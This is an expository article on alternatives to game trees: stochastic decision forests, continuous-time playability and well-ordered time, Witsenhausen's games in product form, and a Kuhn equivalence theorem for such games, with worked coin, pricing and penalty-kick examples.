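A chance player moves at particular points in the tree and picks from a list of outcomes. This suits cards and dice, but financial models often let a share price change at every instant, with no separate moves. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (Rapsch, 2024) allows for such games by replacing the chance player with a single draw before play begins. *Games in product form*, which go back to the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, use neither a chance player nor a tree.

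### Moving at every instant

In an ordinary game tree, following everyone's strategy from the root leads to exactly one leaf. This can fail if players can act at any moment in continuous time. Suppose a player can press a button once, and has the strategy "wait at time 0, and at every later time press the button if I haven't yet". The player can't press it after one second, because the strategy already required pressing it after half a second. The same argument rules out every other time after 0. Never pressing it also violates the strategy, so the strategy has no outcome.

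Other strategies allow more than one outcome. Suppose a lamp is off at time 0, and at any later time the player has the lamp on if and only if it was on at some earlier time. The strategy allows the lamp to stay off forever, or to come on just after one second or just after any other moment.

Both problems arise because continuous time has no next moment after 0. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger worked out which trees avoid them. One way to get such a tree is to allow only *piecewise constant* outcomes, which roughly means that after any change, nothing changes again for a while.

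A chance player in such a game has to obey the same restriction, and the standard model of continuous noise breaks it. *Brownian motion*, the limit of a random walk as its steps become ever smaller and more frequent, isn't constant over any stretch of time, however short. Without claiming that the world is Brownian, Rapsch argues that many models in finance, economics and engineering use such noise and lack a rigorous foundation as games.

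### One draw, many trees

Rapsch models randomness outside the game tree. A draw before the game picks a *scenario*, which settles every random event, such as the whole path of a share price. Each scenario has its own tree, in which only the real players move, and together the trees form a *stochastic decision forest*. The players don't know at the start which tree they are in, but they may learn more about it as they play.

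A game with two coin tosses shows the difference. A player can take a sure 0.7 or play. If they play, the dealer tosses a coin and shows the result, with heads worth 1 and tails 0. The player can then keep this result or swap it for that of a second toss. With a chance player, the tree has three decision nodes, three chance nodes and seven leaves.

The forest has no chance nodes. It has four trees, one for each pair of coin results, and each tree has probability 1/4, two decision nodes and three leaves:

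| Scenario | Take the payment | Play, then keep | Play, then swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| heads, tails | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| tails, tails | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A *random move* links the nodes that stand for the same decision in different trees. This game has two random moves, "take or play" and "keep or swap", each with four nodes. At "take or play" the player can't tell any of the scenarios apart. At "keep or swap" they know how the first coin landed, so they can tell the top two rows from the bottom two, but not the first row from the second. Probability theorists call a record of growing knowledge like this a *filtration*.

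A strategy must choose the same action in scenarios that the player can't yet tell apart. The best strategy is to play, keep heads and swap tails. It wins 1 in the first three scenarios and 0 in the last, for an average of 3/4. Working backwards through the tree with the chance player gives the same average, 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The two versions agree when there are finitely many scenarios. The filtration is then a series of partitions, each at least as fine as the one before, and the groups in each partition work like information sets about the chance player's past moves. The forest is the tree in which the dealer tosses both coins at the start, with its root removed.

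What players learn can also depend on what they do. In one of Rapsch's examples there are two scenarios, and a player makes two choices in a row, which we can call left or right. This gives three random moves: the first choice, the choice after going left and the choice after going right. The player either knows the scenario or doesn't at each of them, which makes eight combinations. But a player who never forgets and knows the scenario at the first move also knows it at the other two, so only five combinations remain:

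| When the player knows the scenario | Number of strategies |
| --- | --- |
| never | 8 |
| only after going left | 16 |
| only after going right | 16 |
| at the second choice, whatever the first was | 32 |
| from the start | 64 |

If only going left reveals the scenario, the player may go left just to find out, even if going right looks better at the time.

### Knowledge that doesn't come in groups

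With continuous noise, partitions are no longer enough to describe what a player knows. Suppose the scenario is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every single number has probability zero, so only the probabilities of larger events, such as "the number is below 1/2", are useful. Rapsch therefore describes a player's knowledge by the family of events for which the player can tell whether they have happened.

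He describes a player who can check, for any countable list of numbers, whether the drawn number is on it. The player can recognise every single number, so grouping the scenarios they can't tell apart puts each number in its own group, as if the player knew everything. But the player can't tell whether the number is below 1/2, because that would require combining uncountably many checks. The checks don't help the player place a bet either, since any countable list has probability zero.

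The trees in a forest can have different shapes. Rapsch describes an *up-and-out option*, a financial contract that the holder can exercise until the share price reaches a set limit, when it expires. The price starts at 1 and the limit is 2. In a scenario where the price reaches 2 on the third day, the holder's tree has no decisions after that.

### Continuous noise, but not continuous play

Removing the chance player solves only half of the problem. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) shows that one can check scenario by scenario whether strategies always lead to exactly one outcome. The noise is fixed within a scenario, so it can't prevent this, but the player with the button has the same difficulty in every scenario's tree.

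In his doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch (2025) makes the limit precise for games whose outcomes are paths of actions over time. These games work properly if and only if time is essentially *well-ordered*, meaning that every set of moments has a first one. A sequence of days is well-ordered, but continuous time isn't, because there is no first moment after 0. So a trader can respond to a price that moves continuously, as long as they trade only at, say, noon each day.

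For games in which players can act at any time, such as choosing when to enter a market, the thesis introduces a looser model built from limits of well-behaved games. Continuous-time models usually allow only strategies for which the model's equations have a unique solution. Rapsch objects that, under this restriction, whether a player may make a choice now depends on later decisions.

### Games in product form

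*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) adapts a model that Witsenhausen published in 1971. The model starts from a set of decisions with no specified order. A *configuration* consists of a state of Nature and one action for each decision. The set of all configurations is a product of smaller sets, one of which is the set of states of Nature. What a player knows when making a decision is again a family of events, but these events can now concern other players' actions as well as chance.

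In one example, Nature tosses a coin, Bob chooses left or right, and Alice chooses top or bottom, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Bob knows how the coin landed, so he can distinguish two groups of four configurations. Alice knows how the coin landed and what Bob chose, so she can distinguish four groups of two. The model doesn't specify whether Bob or Alice moves first, but Bob must, because Alice knows his choice.

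If neither player knew the other's choice, there would be no order between them. This fits the penalty kick better than a tree, which has to put the kicker or the goalkeeper first. The guessing game in which a coin decides who goes first, which cannot be run by a clock, is also easy to write down. The coin is the state of Nature, and neither player has any information.

The model also keeps probabilities separate from the rules about information. Each player can have their own beliefs about Nature, so a common prior is optional. Players can also consider only the worst case, which requires no probabilities.

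### Information that runs in a circle

Without a tree, one finds the outcome by solving equations that require each action to be the one the strategy prescribes, given the state of Nature and the other actions. The equations may have no solution or several. Suppose Alice and Bob each say yes or no, and each knows the other's answer. If each copies the other, there are two solutions, one where both say yes and one where both say no. If Alice copies Bob and Bob says the opposite of Alice, there is no solution.

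Heymann and colleagues call a game *playable* if each combination of strategies and state of Nature has exactly one solution. A tree guarantees this, but in product form it is an extra condition.

A game may be playable, in the sense that any choice of strategies leads to exactly one outcome, and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed, Bob to Alice's right and Carol to Bob's right. Each reaches out to the left or to the right, and if two hands meet, the third person hears a clap and can use that information when choosing. If Alice reaches right unless she hears a clap, while Bob and Carol reach left unless they hear one, the only possible outcome is that Alice's and Bob's hands meet and Carol, hearing the clap, reaches right. Any other strategies also lead to exactly one outcome. But each player needs to know whether the other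 two have clapped before choosing, so nobody can go first.

Witsenhausen excluded such games with a condition called *causality*. It requires that the decisions can be ordered so that no one's information depends on later decisions. The order may differ between configurations. Every game that satisfies the condition is playable. If the game is finite, it can be played step by step, so one can also draw it as a tree.

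### Kuhn's theorem without a tree

In a game tree, a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising at each decision instead of picking a complete plan at random. Heymann and colleagues prove a version of this result for games in product form by giving each decision its own random number between 0 and 1. In a mixed strategy, each of a player's decisions can use all of that player's random numbers, so the choices can be linked, whereas in a behaviour strategy each decision uses only its own number.

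A player has perfect recall here if their decisions can be ordered, in a way that may vary with the configuration, so that at each decision they know everything they knew and did at the earlier ones. If the game is playable, the player has perfect recall and makes finitely many decisions, and some technical conditions hold, then every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probability distribution over configurations. As stated, this theorem is slightly weaker than Kuhn's because the behaviour strategy may depend on Nature's probabilities and the other players' strategies, while Kuhn's works against all of them.

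In another respect it is stronger, because it allows players infinitely many actions. Suppose a shop sets a price between 0 and 1 on Monday and again on Tuesday, and its mixed strategy is to draw one price at random and use it on both days. Kuhn's proof divides by the probability of the earlier choice, which is zero for any exact price. Heymann and colleagues use a more general kind of conditional probability that works in such cases. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to draw a price on Monday, remember it, and use it again on Tuesday.

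A shop that forgot Monday's price couldn't do this, since two separate random prices would almost never match. Heymann and colleagues prove more generally that if a game is finite, the player's decisions have a consistent order, and each decision has at least two actions, then a failure of perfect recall always leaves some mixed strategy without an equivalent behaviour strategy. Aumann had proved a version of the main theorem for infinite sets of actions in 1964. His player could make an infinite sequence of decisions, but in an order fixed beforehand.

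Infinite sets of actions also require care in defining a strategy. Suppose one player offers another a share of a pie, and the second accepts or refuses. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they cannot be assigned a probability. If the second player accepted exactly the offers in such a set, the probability of accepting a random offer would be undefined. In product form, one can exclude this strategy by leaving such sets out of the second player's information.

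### What the alternatives cost

For ordinary finite games, both models are clumsier than a tree. A scenario must specify the outcomes of random events that may never matter, such as the second coin when the player keeps the first. When the odds depend on the players' choices, it must also specify an outcome for each combination of choices. In the penalty kick, a goal, a save or a miss can follow each of the four combinations of aim and dive, so the forest has 3⁴ = 81 trees. Two-player hold'em would need one tree for each of about 56 trillion ways to deal the cards.

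A game in product form needs an action for every decision, including decisions that never come up. The game with two coins has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations but only seven leaves in its tree, because each configuration includes "keep" or "swap" even when the player takes the 0.7.

Most solving algorithms rely on the game tree. CFR, for example, passes reach probabilities down from the root and payoffs back up from the leaves. In a forest, probabilities belong to whole scenarios, so a program has to compute the probability of the next random event by summing over the scenarios that are still possible. For a finite game, it is easier to put the chance nodes back.

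Some basic questions remain open. Heymann and colleagues would like conditions on the action sets and the information that guarantee a playable game. Rapsch left open whether a single clock always works for every branch of every tree in a forest when random moves never swap order from one tree to another and a further technical condition holds. He couldn't easily think of a counterexample.
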